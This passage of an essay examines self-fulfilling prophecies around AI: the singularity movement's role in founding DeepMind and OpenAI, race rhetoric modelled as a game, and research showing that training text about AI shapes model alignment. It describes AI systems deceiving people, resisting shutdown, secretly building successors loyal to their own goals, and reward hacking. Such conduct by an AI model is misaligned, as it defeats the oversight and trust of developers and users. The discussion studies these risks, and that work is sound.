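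The Accord will be tested sooner. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and aim to have a committee of each board review compliance by the end of January. If an auditor finds that a company cannot control its agents and the company delays a product as a result, the Accord will have had an effect that the companies' interests alone would not explain. Outsiders will not be able to tell whether this has happened if the auditors report only to the companies that pay them.

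## When a forecast helps to bring itself about

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, introduced the term with the example of an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot repay its depositors. The depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it does not keep enough cash to repay everyone at once. The people who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right. A self-defeating prophecy, which Merton called "suicidal", leads people to prevent what it predicts, as the warning about CFCs did.

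Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two tests for a self-fulfilling prophecy. First, a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If a teacher expects a pupil to do well and she does, the expectation fulfilled itself only if she would have done worse with a teacher who expected less. Second, at least some of the people involved do not realise that the belief helped to cause the outcome. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is the reason, so Biggs counts keeping left as a convention.

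Belief in a singularity may have helped create the companies now trying to build AGI. Talk of an AI race between countries may start one, and AI systems may learn to behave badly from texts about AI that behaves badly.

### The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel helped start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, in 2006. Yudkowsky's institute owned the name until Kurzweil's Singularity University bought it in 2012, according to *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. At the 2009 meeting, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline (*DeepMind and Google*).

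Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Summit while he and his partners were looking for money to start DeepMind. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel that year, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a *New York Times* profile. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the bishop and knight have equal value but different strengths, and Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day (Business Insider). Thiel provided £1.4 million of the first £2 million DeepMind raised. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports that Thiel's fund held more than a quarter of the company when Google bought it in January 2014.

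Thiel hoped for the singularity, but fear of other people's AI played a larger part in the founding of OpenAI. Google already owned DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI. In May 2015 Altman told Musk in an email, later disclosed in their legal dispute, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December, and fear of one company's attempt to build AGI had thus helped to create another company attempting the same thing.

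In 2023, Altman said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (Smoking Robot (2023)). Altman was answering a critic who had accused people like him of endangering humanity, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But the introduction to Thiel did happen, and it led to DeepMind's first significant investment.

Large AI laboratories would probably have appeared anyway. One participant in *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a forum discussion, argues that if AGI is possible, market forces will eventually produce it. In 2010 those forces were still weak. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, says that Thiel invested partly because the idea was unfashionable, and that by late 2012 he had stopped because it had become expensive and mainstream. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students used a neural network to win an image-recognition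 contest by a wide margin, and Google and Facebook soon hired leading researchers in the field. In 2017 Google engineers who were mainly trying to improve machine translation published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Without the singularity movement, those companies might have kept to products such as translation and advertising for longer. The movement therefore probably brought the pursuit of AGI forward by some years, and it strongly influenced who leads that pursuit. This meets Biggs's first test in part. The second is harder to meet, because Altman openly says that belief in AGI helped to produce the companies building it. Yudkowsky's part in founding these companies makes his prediction of extinction more likely to come true only if competition between them makes AI more dangerous.

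### Talk of a race

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warn that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They accept that the description was already partly accurate, because companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

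A simple game shows how talk alone could start a race. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Each country does best by slowing down if the other slows down, and by racing if the other races. If A thinks that B will slow down with probability p, then A can expect

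slowing down: 10p  
racing: 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p

Slowing down is better for A when p is above two-thirds. Suppose both governments start with an estimate of 70%. Slowing down is then worth 7 and racing 6.8, so both slow down and each gets 10. If a series of alarming speeches lowers both estimates to 60%, slowing down is worth 6 and racing 6.4, so both race and each gets 4. Neither the technology nor the governments' goals have changed. But each government now sees the other racing and may conclude that the speeches were right. Biggs's second test requires this misunderstanding.

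If racing against a country that had slowed down were worth 12 instead of 8, racing would be better whatever the other country did, and speeches would make no difference. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it increases the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. Such risks would make winning worth less than it seems. If winning is worth 12 but the winner has a one-in-three chance of losing control and getting nothing, its expected value falls to 8. A government that overlooked this danger would race even if it fully trusted its rival.

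Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful, but the United States went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles. By about 1970 the Soviet Union did have more long-range missiles than the United States. The American missiles were one reason for the Soviet build-up, though Soviet leaders might have wanted a large force anyway.

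Some of the people who describe AI development as a race between the United States and China have an interest in others believing it. In an essay against safety regulation, Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research that ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies making the same case in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Companies that want government contracts or lighter regulation benefit from this belief whether or not it is true. Chinese companies now build strong models, so the race is not imaginary. It is much less clear whether the two countries would have competed as hard if fewer people had told them that only one could win.

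Asking people to stop talking about a race would probably achieve little. Merton thought that a self-fulfilling prophecy ends only when people abandon the original belief, but he doubted that education campaigns could persuade them to, because the educators often share the belief. Governments made bank runs much rarer by insuring deposits, so that people who left their money in the bank no longer risked losing it. Inspections could similarly make it less risky to slow down AI development. Suppose they gave A enough warning of cheating that slowing down alone was worth 3 instead of 0. A would then do better by slowing down whenever p was above one-third, so it could slow down even if it thought its rival would probably race.

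The same reasoning applies to companies. In June 2026 Hassabis described the "most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He called for regulation that could keep up with the technology. A safety rule enforced on every company would also protect careful companies from losing business to reckless ones.

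### What AI systems learn from texts about AI

Before developers teach a language model to be helpful, they train it on text that includes film plots, news stories and research papers about AI that deceives people or resists being shut down. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that a model might learn from such texts how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way when developers tell it that it is one.

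Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which makes it very small by current standards. The basic version learned from about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words, of ordinary text. The researchers then changed what three other versions read:

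- For the filtered version, they removed documents that mentioned AI or portrayed other intelligent non-human characters negatively. The filter caught 9.3% of the main training text, and they replaced it with repeats of the remaining documents.
- For the second version, they added AI-written documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does the wrong thing. These made up about 1% of the text.
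- For the third, they added a similar amount of text in which the AI faces such a choice and does the right thing.

They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. Articles about AI safety were the source of 2,671 questions, and the added documents described situations like those in these questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them, so these tested whether what the models had learned carried over to new situations.

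| Training text | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Text about AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Badly behaved AI added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Well-behaved AI added** | 9% | 6% |

The experiment gives strong evidence that training text about AI affects how models answer questions about AI's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that stories about hostile AI make models hostile. Adding such stories raised the rate of misaligned answers by only six percentage points on the article questions and had no effect on the others. Random guessing would produce misaligned answers 50% of the time, so a rate of 51% shows no real preference for them. Removing texts about AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed favourable and neutral discussions along with the hostile ones, so the result doesn't show which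 kind caused the misaligned answers.

### What remained after further training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same further training, which included examples of safe behaviour. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained earlier on text about well-behaved AI still did better than the basic version, giving misaligned answers to 9% of the article questions compared with 34%.

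After further training, the version that had read more about badly behaved AI gave fewer misaligned answers than the basic version. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. However, some models that saw the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training still gave more misaligned answers after the further training. The order in which a model reads things therefore seems to matter, but nobody yet has a good explanation of how.

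Companies' leading models are far larger than those in the experiment, and their developers use further training that the experiment left out, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks. The researchers could train each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Choosing the acceptable answer to a short question is also much easier than behaving well during hours of unsupervised work. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might also learn to game tests because developers reward high scores, even without stories about it in their training data.

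*Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* lists a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The study found that training on documents that merely discussed reward hacking could make a model more likely to do it, but that further training removed the most serious effects. This supports Turner's general idea in a model closer to commercial ones, though the experiment used specially written documents and did not measure the effect of ordinary science fiction. Turner himself has called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

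### Filtering, better examples and silence

Developers could filter out texts about dangerous AI, add texts about well-behaved AI, or ask people to write less about catastrophe.

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned answers in the experiment, but it leaves a model with little information about the dangers it might have to help people avoid. Filtering makes more sense for a narrow class of texts that a misaligned model could use to avoid detection, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor their models.

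Adding good examples worked much better, and it doesn't require retraining a model from the beginning. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of the first stage of training, the finished model gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on them throughout that stage. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. The good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. A developer who relied on good examples alone could later undo their effect by accident.

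Writing less about catastrophe is the least promising remedy. The researchers added roughly 5.5 billion tokens about badly behaved AI, equivalent to some 40,000 long books, to get a rise of six percentage points. Other models train on far more text than these did, so they would not change noticeably if one writer stopped writing about catastrophe. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* makes the same point about self-censorship, and another worries that people will use Turner's idea to mock anyone who warns about AI.

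If every writer stopped, the effect on models might be larger, but engineers, officials and voters would lose a source of information about the dangers. Developers can keep a document out of a model's training without keeping it from people. Open discussion also provides material for good examples. Tice and colleagues based their documents about well-behaved AI on questions drawn from safety writing, including *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so someone first has to work out what the harmful action might be.
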